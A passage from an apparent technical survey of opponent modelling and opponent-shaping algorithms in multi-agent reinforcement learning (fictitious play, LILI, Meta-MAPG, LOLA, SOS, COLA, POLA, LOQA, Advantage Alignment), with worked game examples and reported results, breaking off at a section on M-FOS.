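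The simplest thing to infer is how often the opponent takes each action. Many neural-network models instead infer a latent type, a short list of numbers that summarises the opponent's current style of play. Others infer the opponent's goals, so that the agent can work out which action would serve those goals in a situation the opponent has not yet faced. A model may also infer beliefs, such as which cards a poker player thinks a rival holds. *SOM* (2026) mentions a method that does this with variational autoencoders, networks trained to compress data into a few numbers and rebuild it from them.

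The agent can use these inferences to calculate a best response to the predicted actions, or to simulate several moves ahead, with the model supplying the opponent's replies. It can also feed the latent type into its policy network, so that the same network plays differently against different opponents. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes an agent with no separate opponent model. A single network chooses actions based on the history of play, and any inference about the opponent happens inside it. The network does not need refitting when the opponent changes, but the length of history it can take in limits how many opponents it can model.

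### Fictitious play in matching pennies

Fictitious play is one of the oldest opponent models. The player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats these frequencies as the opponent's policy and plays the best response to them.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The matcher's security level is 0, which it can guarantee by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

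Suppose the matcher uses fictitious play and shows heads when the counts are tied. The table shows two games. In the first, the opponent shows heads in seven rounds out of ten and ignores what the matcher does. In the second, the opponent knows the matcher's rule, tracks the same counts and shows the opposite of what the matcher will show. The matcher's coin comes first in each pair.

| Round | Fixed opponent: heads–tails so far | Coins | Matcher's total | Informed opponent: heads–tails so far | Coins | Matcher's total |
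|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | H, H | 1 | 0–0 | H, T | −1 |
| 2 | 1–0 | H, T | 0 | 0–1 | T, H | −2 |
| 3 | 1–1 | H, H | 1 | 1–1 | H, T | −3 |
| 4 | 2–1 | H, H | 2 | 1–2 | T, H | −4 |
| 5 | 3–1 | H, T | 1 | 2–2 | H, T | −5 |
| 6 | 3–2 | H, H | 2 | 2–3 | T, H | −6 |
| 7 | 4–2 | H, H | 3 | 3–3 | H, T | −7 |
| 8 | 5–2 | H, H | 4 | 3–4 | T, H | −8 |
| 9 | 6–2 | H, T | 3 | 4–4 | H, T | −9 |
| 10 | 6–3 | H, H | 4 | 4–5 | T, H | −10 |

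The matcher gains 4 points from the fixed opponent and loses all ten rounds to the informed one. The informed opponent shows each side five times, so the matcher's estimate of the frequencies is close to correct by the end. The matcher loses because the order of the opponent's moves depends on the matcher's own rule, and frequencies cannot capture that dependence. If the matcher tossed a coin whenever the counts were tied, the opponent could predict its move only every second round, and the matcher would lose 5 points on average.

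The best response to past frequencies is always the action that would have earned the most so far. Fictitious play is therefore an extreme form of the mean-based learning described earlier. It lacks the randomness that gives Hedge its no-regret guarantee. In the second game, showing heads every time would have earned 0, so the matcher's regret is 10 after ten rounds and keeps growing by one point per round.

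### When the opponent changes

A common way to handle a changing opponent is to detect a change and then learn a new response. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) argues that this works only if the opponent's behaviour stays the same long enough for the agent to model it. The paper instead uses the structure of the opponent's learning process to build a series of representations of the opponent, from which the agent predicts the opponent's next action.

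*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) deals with the same lag by simulation. The agent fits a model to the opponent's past behaviour, then uses a model of the environment to work out how the opponent could improve its policy. The improved policy gives a second prediction of the opponent's behaviour, and further rounds of simulation give predictions for an opponent that reasons more deeply. The agent mixes all the predictions, using Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that match the opponent's real behaviour.

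Matching pennies shows how the weighting works. Suppose the matcher initially gives a 90% chance to an opponent that chooses at random, showing heads 70% of the time, and a 10% chance to one that always counters fictitious play. It then sees tails, heads, tails, heads, as in the second game. The random opponent would produce this sequence with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.044, and the countering opponent with certainty, so the probability of the countering opponent rises from 10% to about 72%. The matcher should now do the opposite of what fictitious play prescribes, but a cleverer opponent could anticipate that too, and this reasoning has no natural stopping point.

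### LILI: predicting the next strategy

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, avoided this regress by learning directly how an opponent's behaviour in one interaction follows from the one before. Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that the other agent keeps to one strategy during an interaction and may change it before the next. A list of eight numbers, zⁱ, represents the strategy in interaction i. The change follows a rule f that the agent does not know:

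zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ),

where τⁱ is the agent's own record of interaction i, including its actions and rewards.

The agent never observes z, so it learns the strategies indirectly. An encoder network takes in τⁱ and outputs an estimate of zⁱ⁺¹. A decoder network uses this estimate to predict what will happen to the agent in interaction i+1 and the rewards it will get. Training the two networks together makes z carry whatever information about the other agent is useful for those predictions. The agent's policy takes z as an extra input.

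Up to this point, the agent only anticipates. It starts to influence the other agent when it maximises reward across interactions,

Σᵢ γⁱ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, zⁱ)],

where R is the reward in state sₜ and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the agent counted only the current interaction, it would take z as given. When later interactions count too, behaviour that leads the other agent to a convenient strategy earns more in total, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours it. Xie and colleagues added no separate reward for influence.

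In the simplest test of LILI, the agent chases a hidden target on a circle. After each interaction, the target moves 0.2 radians clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI trained only on the current interaction went as close to the target as it could, wherever the target was. The full version stopped short or overshot to keep the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point. It scored −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that could see the target and −5.05 for soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that does not model the other agent.

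LILI coped well with noise in this task, scoring about −1.7 even when the random variation in the target's steps was as large as the average step. It did worse when the target responded to a longer history. LILI scored −0.90 when the target responded to the majority of the agent's last three finishes, but −4.49 when it responded to the majority of the last eleven, not far from soft actor-critic's −5.16.

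In an air-hockey game between two robot arms, the agent blocked shots from a striker that aimed away from its last position. Soft actor-critic blocked 44% of the last 100 shots and LILI blocked 91%. The agent also got a bonus for blocks on the left. The version without influence faced left shots about a third of the time. Full LILI raised this to 41% and increased average reward from 1.00 to 1.15. The maximum share of left shots was 50%, because the striker never aims at the same place twice in a row.

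Only these two of Xie and colleagues' tests could reveal influence. In their lunar-landing task, the target alternates whatever the agent does, and in their two driving tasks, all the other car's strategies suit the agent equally well.

In all of these tests, the opponents followed fixed, hand-written rules that linked the last interaction to the next, so they were not learning. LILI therefore found a good response to a fixed rule with a memory, much like an agent that gets a tit-for-tat player to cooperate. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other agents trained by reinforcement learning may not have the predictable strategies their method assumes. The policy that influenced the robot striker was also too brittle to use against people.

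### Meta-MAPG: including the other agent's updates

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested their agent against opponents that did learn. Both agents play a batch of episodes, update their policies by policy gradient and repeat this several times. The method, called Meta-MAPG, searches for the starting policy that gives the agent the highest total return over the whole chain of updates. The gradient for the return after a given update is the expected value of that return multiplied by

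∇ log π(τ₀ | φ₀ⁱ) + Σ ∇ log π(τₗ | φₗⁱ) + Σ ∇ log π(τₗ | φₗ⁻ⁱ).

Here φₗⁱ is the agent's policy after l updates, φₗ⁻ⁱ is the other agents' policy, τₗ is the resulting play, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the starting policy φ₀ⁱ. The sums run over the updates so far. The three parts measure how the starting policy affects the agent's first actions, the agent's later policies and the other agents' later policies. Kim and colleagues call the last part the peer-learning term. An earlier method, Meta-PG, omits this term and so treats the others' learning as something the agent cannot affect.

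They illustrate the difference with a game in which each player's policy is a single number. The agent earns the product of the two numbers and the opponent loses the same amount. Suppose the opponent starts at 1, the agent starts at x, and both use the paper's step size of 0.75. After one update the agent is at x + 0.75 and the opponent at 1 − 0.75x, so the agent earns

(x + 0.75)(1 − 0.75x).

Starting from x = 0, the agent earns 0.75. If it ignores its effect on the opponent, it will keep raising x until the opponent's new number falls to 0, at x = 4/3, where the agent earns nothing. If it takes the effect into account, it will settle at x ≈ 0.29 and earn about 0.81. In Kim and colleagues' runs with random opponents, Meta-PG likewise got worse during training, while Meta-MAPG reached a winning strategy.

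In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the opponents started with policies that depended only on the previous round, some mostly cooperative and others mostly defecting. The agent trained against 400 of them and then played 40 new ones, which kept learning as naive learners throughout the test. Kim and colleagues compared the agent with Meta-PG, a successor to Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, and a naive learner.

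These three mostly began by defecting, and their opponents soon learned to defect as well. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated in the first batch of episodes, then defected while the opponent was still trying to cooperate. Its reward over the chain of updates was 13.77, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. When the opponents' starting policies came from a different distribution, Meta-MAPG scored 11.12 and Meta-PG scored 7.60. The Meta-MAPG agent's advantage was temporary, since its returns tended to fall with each update as the opponent learned to defect.

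In rock-paper-scissors, the agent lost slightly in the first two batches and won much more in the later ones. The comparison agents won early, but their opponents then began playing each action a third of the time. The peer-learning term made little difference when two agents shared a reward for making a simulated robot run, because the partner was already learning to do what benefited both.

Meta-MAPG needs the other agents' policy parameters during training. A version that estimated them from observed actions did worse, though still better than Meta-PG. Opponents were also harder to influence when they updated after fewer episodes, because their updates were noisier. The test opponents had new starting policies but learned by the same method as the training opponents, so the results don't show how the agent would do against a different kind of learner.

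### Recognising weak play from memory

Much of the later work concentrates on recognising opponents quickly through in-context learning, in which a network adapts using its memory of past events while its weights stay fixed. In *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*, Jing, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on games against ten fixed opponents. The network learned to choose good replies, imitate the opponent and estimate the value of a position. During play, the agent simulated a few moves ahead for each legal action, using the imitation to predict the opponent's moves, and usually took the action with the best result.

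Their agent did better than Meta-MAPG and other methods in a pursuit game, a foraging game and a cooperative kitchen. It did so despite correctly predicting only 60% to 80% of familiar opponents' actions, depending on the game, and 46% to 64% of unfamiliar opponents' actions. The opponents switched at random between fixed policies and did not learn, so Meta-MAPG's extra term had no learning to influence. Jing and colleagues warn that opponents that learn continuously may be harder for their agent to adapt to.

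*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) applied in-context learning to two simplified forms of poker, Kuhn poker and Leduc Hold'em. Strong poker programs usually approximate a Nash equilibrium, which breaks even or better against anyone but does not take full advantage of weak players. AlphaExploitem adds a transformer that summarises each earlier hand against the same opponent and then combines the summaries. It trained against strong versions of itself, older versions, and hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that always folds.

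To measure the value of this memory, Murgoci and colleagues tested the same trained agent with the earlier hands visible and hidden. The figures are average winnings per hand, in units of the larger forced bet:

| Game and opponents | Earlier hands visible | Earlier hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
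| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The gap is good evidence that the agent identifies its opponents, since only its knowledge of their earlier play differs between the columns. Hiding the history may exaggerate the benefit, because a network that relies on its memory could play unusually badly without it. But a separate agent that had no memory of earlier hands, and trained only against strong versions of itself, also won about 0.5 per hand in Leduc. None of the weak players learned during the test, though one alternated between two fixed policies every 50 hands.

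### Language models as opponent modellers

A language model can serve as an opponent model without further training. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) adapts a variant of fictitious play to repeated negotiation. The method gives a language model the record of earlier negotiations and instructs it to play the opponent, so that the agent can try moves against it. Fine-tuning a model on each new opponent would need more data and time than a live negotiation allows.

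The simulation treats the opponent as stationary by reproducing its average behaviour over time. The paper uses a mathematical result to argue that the agent can still adapt to an opponent whose policy varies. This does not require predicting the next change. In matching pennies, for example, a player can lose by relying on averages. *SOM*, which builds a structured causal model of the opponent for language-model agents, says that opponent modelling for such agents has not yet been adequately explored.

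### Unfamiliar opponents and the cost of probing

A model trained on one set of opponents can mislead an agent that meets others. *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several modelling methods with a simple agent that imitated good responses regardless of its opponent. The modelling methods did better during training, but most of them often did worse than the simple agent against unseen opponents.

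Their remedy is a more varied training set. They bred opponents to be strong and to behave differently from one another, then selected 30 for training. This generally improved results against unseen opponents compared with hand-written opponents or ordinary self-play. Larger sets generally helped too, although some methods did worse with them in the pursuit game. The test opponents again switched between fixed policies, and the paper leaves it to future work to generate opponents that evolve.

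Even with a good training set, an agent does not know which opponent it is facing now. To find out, it may have to try an action that could lower its total payoff. For example, two players may have been cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5/3/1/0, with 100 rounds remaining. The opponent might be an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player or a player that always defects once the other has defected, and all three behave identically until someone defects.

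The agent could defect once, then cooperate and watch how the opponent responds. If the opponent keeps cooperating, the agent defects from then on and scores 498 points instead of the 300 from continued cooperation. Tit-for-tat punishes the agent once and then forgives it, leaving it with 299. If the opponent is still defecting a round later, it will not forgive, so the agent defects for the rest of the game and scores 102. The probe gains 198 points in the best case and loses 198 in the worst, so it is worthwhile only if the unconditional cooperator is slightly more likely than the unforgiving player. An agent that learns by trial and error in simulation can probe unforgiving players many times without real consequences, but it still has to decide whether to take the risk with each new partner.

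### Exploiting without becoming exploitable

An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent can itself be exploited. In matching pennies, a matcher that always shows heads earns 0.4 per round against an opponent that shows heads 70% of the time, but an opponent that notices can take 1 point per round from it. If the matcher shows heads only 60% of the time, the possible loss falls to 0.2 and the gain to 0.08. The gain is two fifths of the possible loss in both cases, so caution alone does not improve the ratio.

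Safe-exploitation methods let an agent risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. A mistake here is an action that loses on average even against equilibrium play, such as folding the highest card in Kuhn poker when facing a bet. Each mistake earns an equilibrium player a surplus over its guaranteed average. Winnings from lucky cards do not count towards this surplus. The agent can then switch to a strategy that exploits the opponent, as long as its worst-case expected loss is no greater than the surplus. This keeps its expected total from falling below what equilibrium play guarantees.

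The method permits no exploitation in matching pennies, because a player that shows each side half the time averages 0 against every opponent, so no opponent's mistake can give that player a surplus.

AlphaExploitem has no limit of this kind. Murgoci and colleagues tested it against an equilibrium player in Leduc and found that it came close to breaking even. This is limited evidence of safety, because an equilibrium player does not adjust to exploit its opponent. In matching pennies, for example, a player that always shows heads also breaks even against an opponent that shows each side half the time. A stronger test would be to train a new opponent to beat the finished agent.

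Safe exploitation also protects players less in games where their interests partly coincide. It would not have prevented Press and Dyson's extortion, because the player that gave in still earned more than its security level.

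## Differentiating through another agent's learning step

In 2017, Foerster and colleagues published Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an algorithm that uses a forecast of another agent's next policy to influence that policy, rather than only prepare for it. LOLA works out how the other agent's next update depends on the agent's own policy, then adjusts that policy to make the update more favourable. Later algorithms kept this idea and tried to fix LOLA's weaknesses.

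### The shaping term

Suppose that agent 2 is a naive learner. After the next batch of episodes it will change its parameters by

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²),

where ∇₂ is the gradient over agent 2's parameters and η is the step size that agent 1 assumes agent 2 uses. This step depends on θ¹, because agent 1's policy affects which changes would raise agent 2's return. A LOLA agent therefore tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its own return after agent 2 has taken the step. If the step is small, this is approximately

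V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

Differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives three terms:

∇₁V¹ + (∇₁Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹ + (∇₁∇₂V¹) Δθ².

The first term, ∇₁V¹, is the gradient a naive learner would follow. The middle term is the shaping term, in which ∇₂V¹ shows which changes in agent 2's policy would benefit agent 1, and ∇₁Δθ² measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter agent 2's step. The last term adapts agent 1's policy to agent 2's step, which it treats as fixed.

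Foerster and colleagues dropped the last term to concentrate on shaping, which leaves the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

Zhang and Lesser's earlier method, which later papers call LookAhead, does the reverse: it keeps the last term and has no shaping term.

The designer of a LOLA agent writes the other agent's learning rule into the LOLA agent's update, so the LOLA agent does not discover from its rewards that the other agent learns. LOLA can therefore show how much an agent can gain by influencing a learner, but not whether an agent would learn to do this from reward alone.

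### A game with two numbers

A small game shows what the shaping term does. Player 1 chooses a number x and gets −x² + 2y. Player 2 chooses a number y and gets −(y − x)². Player 2 wants to match x, while player 1 wants y to be high but loses reward as x moves away from 0.

If both are naive learners, player 1 follows the gradient −2x until x is 0. Player 2 follows it there, and both get 0.

If player 1 uses LOLA, it expects player 2 to change y by 2η(x − y). Raising x by 1 would increase that step by 2η, and each unit of y is worth 2 to player 1, so the shaping term is 4η. Player 1's gradient becomes −2x + 4η, which is zero at x = 2η. If player 2's real steps are small enough for y to settle, y also ends at 2η, and player 1 gets 4η − 4η².

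| Assumed learning rate η | Final x and y | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1's Stackelberg value is 1. If it commits to x and player 2 matches it, player 1 gets −x² + 2x, which is highest at x = 1. LOLA reaches this value when η is 0.5 because a step of that size takes player 2 exactly to x. At 0.25 the imagined step covers half the distance, so LOLA counts half of the eventual benefit and stops raising x too early. At 1 the imagined step covers twice the distance, so LOLA counts the benefit twice and raises x too far. If η were above 1, player 1 would do worse than a naive learner.

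Player 2 ends with 0 in every case, which is the most it can ever get, though it may get slightly less while it catches up with x. A shaper can therefore gain from another agent's learning without leaving that agent worse off in the end.

### LOLA in repeated games

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 benefits if agent 2 cooperates more. Agent 2 will learn to cooperate more if agent 1 cooperates after agent 2 cooperates and defects after agent 2 defects. The shaping term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity.

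Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents 50 times, with exact gradients and access to each other's parameters. The agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 that mutual cooperation earns, and most of them learned something like tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, they averaged −1.17, well above the −1.98 of naive pairs.

The results also include mixed pairs. Second-order LOLA, in the last column, assumes that the other player uses LOLA. The row player's average comes first:

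| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

LOLA earned more than the naive learner it faced. But the naive learner also earned more against LOLA than against another naive learner, and it stayed above its security level of −2. LOLA took the larger share of a surplus that two naive learners would not have produced.

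In these figures, a player earns more by using LOLA than by learning naively, whether its partner is naive or uses LOLA. Against a LOLA player, second-order LOLA earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earned. Foerster and colleagues concluded that players had no incentive to keep moving to higher orders. Their evidence for this covers one game and only learning rules that follow local gradients. They suspected that a wider search might find ways to exploit LOLA, and Lu and colleagues later trained a shaper that exploited it.

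In repeated matching pennies, naive learners moved towards nearly deterministic policies and took turns exploiting each other. With exact gradients, LOLA pairs reached the equilibrium of equal probabilities 98.8% of the time, while naive pairs never did. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA player anticipates how exploiting an imbalance in its opponent's play would leave it exposed to the opponent's next learning step. In round-robin tournaments against several older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies.

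The Coin Game tests whether the idea works with neural networks. Red and blue agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Agents that collect everything average 0 points, because the penalties cancel out the gains. Naive learners ended up taking coins of either colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. When LOLA agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour, that share fell to about 60%.

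### Looking further than one step

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so its results depend heavily on the assumed learning rate. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compared several algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma and found that all of them, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection when this rate was low. A higher rate strengthens the shaping term, but LOLA's approximation is reliable only for small steps. The approximation is exact in the game with two numbers because player 1's payoff is a straight-line function of y.

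An agent can instead calculate its effect on several of the other agent's future updates. It must work through the updates in order and keep track of every intermediate step, which is slow if the other agent's policy is a large network. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of looking further ahead.

Best Response Shaping trains a separate network, the detective, to approximate the best response to any agent. The detective bases its response on the returns from simulated games between that agent and a random opponent. The agent then differentiates through the detective to find out how changing its policy would change the response. In the game with two numbers, a perfect detective would always answer with y = x, so the agent would reach its Stackelberg value without guessing a learning rate.

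Meta-Value Learning estimates how changes in the agents' policies will affect returns over the long run. An agent can then improve its policy by following the gradient of this estimate. According to Aghajohari and colleagues, the estimate has to cover whole policies, so it becomes harder to learn as the policies gain parameters.

### When both agents expect to steer

LOLA assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) constructs a game in which two LOLA agents both end up worse off than if they had learned naively.

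Two riders sit facing opposite ways on a tandem bicycle and pedal with forces x and y. The first rider's payoff is 2x − (x + y)², and the second's is 2y − (x + y)². Each prefers to pedal its own way, but both suffer if their forces do not cancel. When x + y = 1, neither rider can gain by changing only its own force, and their payoffs average 0.

A LOLA player expects that if it pushes harder, the other player will push less after its next update. Both players therefore push harder, and neither backs off as the other expected. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". With a learning rate of 0.1, x + y settles at 4/3 and the payoffs average −4/9.

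The expectation would have been correct against a naive learner. Then x would keep rising and y would keep falling, while their sum settled at 1.125. Player 1's payoff would grow and player 2's would fall, both without limit, even though each of player 2's updates would improve its payoff against player 1's current force. The shaping term has the same formula in this game as in the game with two numbers, but here the shaper gains by making the learner worse off.

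Letcher and colleagues fixed the problems that arise when two shapers learn against each other with an algorithm called Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). SOS adds the shaping term, multiplied by a number p between 0 and 1, to the LookAhead update. It lowers p when full shaping would pull the update too far against LookAhead's direction. It also makes p very small when both players' ordinary gradients are close to zero, as they are near an equilibrium.

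SOS provably converges to a stable fixed point if it starts near one and takes small enough steps. At a fixed point, every player's ordinary gradient is zero. SOS averaged 0 over 300 runs of the tandem game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA did, while LookAhead mostly defected. LookAhead also predicts the other agent's next step, so this suggests that LOLA's cooperation comes from shaping and not from prediction alone.

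SOS limits the damage from the mistaken assumption but does not correct it. One could instead assume that the other player uses LOLA, then that it assumes the same, and so on, but Willi and colleagues showed that this sequence may never converge. In the tandem game with both forces at 0 and a learning rate of 1, a naive learner would increase its force by 2. LOLA without its small-step approximation would increase it by 6, second-order LOLA by 14 and third-order LOLA by 30.

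Their own algorithm, Consistent LOLA or COLA, avoids the sequence by looking for two update rules that are each correct about the other. If f₁ and f₂ are the rules and α is the learning rate, they must satisfy

f₁ = α ∇₁[V¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂)] and f₂ = α ∇₂[V²(θ¹ + f₁, θ²)].

COLA represents both rules as neural networks that take both players' parameters as input, and trains them to make the two sides of each equation as close as possible. At a high assumed learning rate, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, playing a noisier version of tit-for-tat.

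Willi and colleagues showed that even mutually consistent learning rules can move players away from the stable fixed points of the tandem game. This disproved the earlier suspicion that LOLA players pushed too hard because each was wrong about the other. A likely reason players move away is that each rule still treats the other player's current step as a response to its own, although both players update at the same time and neither sees the other's new policy until afterwards. The original form of LOLA also led to a crash in Chicken, a game where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

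### The same behaviour with different parameters

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, which a rival would normally keep private. Foerster and colleagues instead used a model fitted to the other agent's recent actions. But networks with different parameters can behave identically, so observing behaviour cannot show which of them the other agent uses. For example, rearranging the units in a layer together with their connections leaves every output unchanged.

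Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA's results depend on how a policy is parameterised. They gave two networks the same architecture and policy but different weights, and a single LOLA update left the networks with very different policies. Even when a policy consisted of only five probabilities, LOLA failed to learn tit-for-tat after they changed how the parameters encoded those probabilities.

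The game with two numbers shows why this happens. Suppose that player 2 stores its choice as z, with y = 2z. The game has not changed, but a gradient step in z now moves y four times as far as before, because the factor of 2 enters once in the gradient and again when z is converted into y. With an assumed learning rate of 0.25, LOLA therefore behaves as it did with a rate of 1. Player 1 raises x to 2 and gets 0 instead of 0.75. (This again assumes that player 2's real steps are small enough for it to settle.)

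Proximal LOLA, or POLA, measures the size of an update by how much behaviour changes. Agent 1 considers each possible new policy π for itself and predicts agent 2's response, π²′, by solving

maximise V²(π, π²′) − β_in D(π², π²′).

It then chooses its own policy by solving

maximise V¹(π, π²′) − β_out D(π¹, π).

Here π¹ and π² are the current policies, and D measures how differently two policies act in the same situations. The β values set the penalties for changing behaviour. Because neither formula refers to parameters, POLA gives the same new policy however a network encodes the old one, as long as each problem has a unique solution. For the same reason, an opponent model only has to reproduce the other agent's behaviour.

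Solving these problems exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solutions with repeated gradient steps. They report that POLA learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA when the policies were neural networks, including when agents had to infer each other's policies. But the approximation makes POLA slow, because the agent still has to differentiate through the other agent's simulated updates.

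### Steering through the value of actions

Aghajohari and colleagues removed the simulated updates altogether. Their algorithm, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness or LOQA, assumes that the other agent tends to choose whichever actions are worth most to it. The probability that it takes action b in situation s is approximately

exp Q²(s, b) / Σ exp Q²(s, b′),

where Q²(s, b) is the return it can expect after taking b, and the sum covers all its actions. If cooperation and defection are worth the same, each has a probability of one half. If the LOQA agent starts to retaliate and lowers the value of defection by 1, the probability of defection falls to about 27%.

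The LOQA agent can therefore influence the other agent by changing how it responds to each of that agent's actions. It estimates the effect with an ordinary policy gradient, using the rewards that followed in play. Its update combines the naive term, which makes its own successful actions more likely, with a shaping term, which makes the other agent's actions more likely if they benefited the LOQA agent and less likely if they harmed it.

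LOQA learned a policy similar to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, its average reward against itself was about 0.3, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, LOQA averaged −0.05 and POLA averaged −0.03, so neither lost much. Training LOQA took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA.

LOQA makes this saving through an assumption about how the other agent chooses actions, which leaves out how fast that agent learns. An agent that had only just begun to learn the value of its actions would not yet respond as the formula predicts. The algorithm also needs the other agent's value function or an estimate of it, so the LOQA agent must know or infer what the other agent is rewarded for.

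### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the same idea to a single change in a standard policy gradient. The advantage of a pair of moves is the return an agent can expect after them minus the return it could expect beforehand. An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t, A¹ₜ, with

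A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ₌₀₎^(t−1) γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) A²ₜ.

The brackets contain the sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier moves, which is positive if the interaction has gone better for the agent than expected. The discount factor γ gives older moves less weight. A²ₜ is the other agent's current advantage, which shows whether the current moves are good for that agent. The number β sets the strength of the shaping term and is larger if the other agent's choices depend more sharply on their value.

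Multiplying the past term by the present term produces reciprocity. If the interaction has gone well for the agent, the product encourages actions that benefit the other agent and discourages those that harm it. If it has gone badly, the product does the opposite. The agent thus rewards the other agent for earlier moves that helped, which makes those moves more valuable to the other agent and more likely in future.

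For example, suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the other agent, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If there has been one earlier move and its advantage to the agent was 2, the bracket is 1.8 and the added term is 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 4.86. The total is −1 + 4.86 = 3.86, so cooperation becomes more likely even though its immediate advantage to the agent is negative. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −5.86 and cooperation becomes less likely.

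The formula needs no second derivatives or access to the other agent's parameters, but it does require an estimate of the other agent's advantages. Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term is the same apart from a scaling factor. They also present LOLA as a form of Advantage Alignment, but this connection is weaker because their proof expands (∇₁∇₂V¹)Δθ², which the original LOLA dropped, rather than the term that shapes the other agent's step. In another theorem, they show that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. This rules out the kind of overshooting seen in the tandem game, but it also means the term cannot lead two agents out of permanent mutual defection if they start exactly there.

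Advantage Alignment agents learned policies close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and performed about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game. Duque and colleagues also tested a negotiation game in which two agents bid for items that one values at 5 and the other at 1. If both bid the maximum for everything, they split each item equally, and each gets 3 from one item of each kind. If each instead bids 5 for the item it values more and 1 for the other, each gets about 4.33. Agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard policy-gradient method, learned to bid high for everything. Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate with each other without letting an agent that always bids high exploit them.

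The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two agents that harvested greedily. On a scale where random play scores 0, the best of ten Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, while no other method averaged more than 0.94. The Advantage Alignment agents kept more apple bushes alive for longer. Researchers have since applied the method to language models.

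### Tests of cooperation and tests of exploitation

Most of these experiments measured whether agents would cooperate and whether they could protect themselves. Letcher et al. and Willi et al. paired each algorithm with itself, and Zhao et al. aimed for more reliable reciprocity. The tests of LOQA and Advantage Alignment added other opponents, but only after the trained agents' policies were fixed. The opponents that always cooperated or always defected could not learn either, so these tests could not show whether an agent would steer another's learning.

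LOLA was the exception, because Foerster and colleagues tested it against a naive learner that was still updating. LOLA averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54, which is direct evidence that LOLA had an advantage. They did not run the freezing test, but a naive learner is essentially LOLA without the shaping term, and two naive learners averaged −1.99, so the term made a difference.

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with an agent that always cooperates, although they could have earned more by exploiting it and taking its coins as well. They had learned to reciprocate, but they did not adjust to a partner that would never retaliate.

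## Learning to steer over many updates without modelling the learning rule

A LOLA agent can steer another learner only because its designer wrote that learner's update rule into it. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), instead has a shaper play against a simulated learner through a long series of updates and rewards the shaper for its total score over the whole series. The shaper learns by trial and error which ways of playing lead to high totals, so it does not need the update rule.

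### The meta-game

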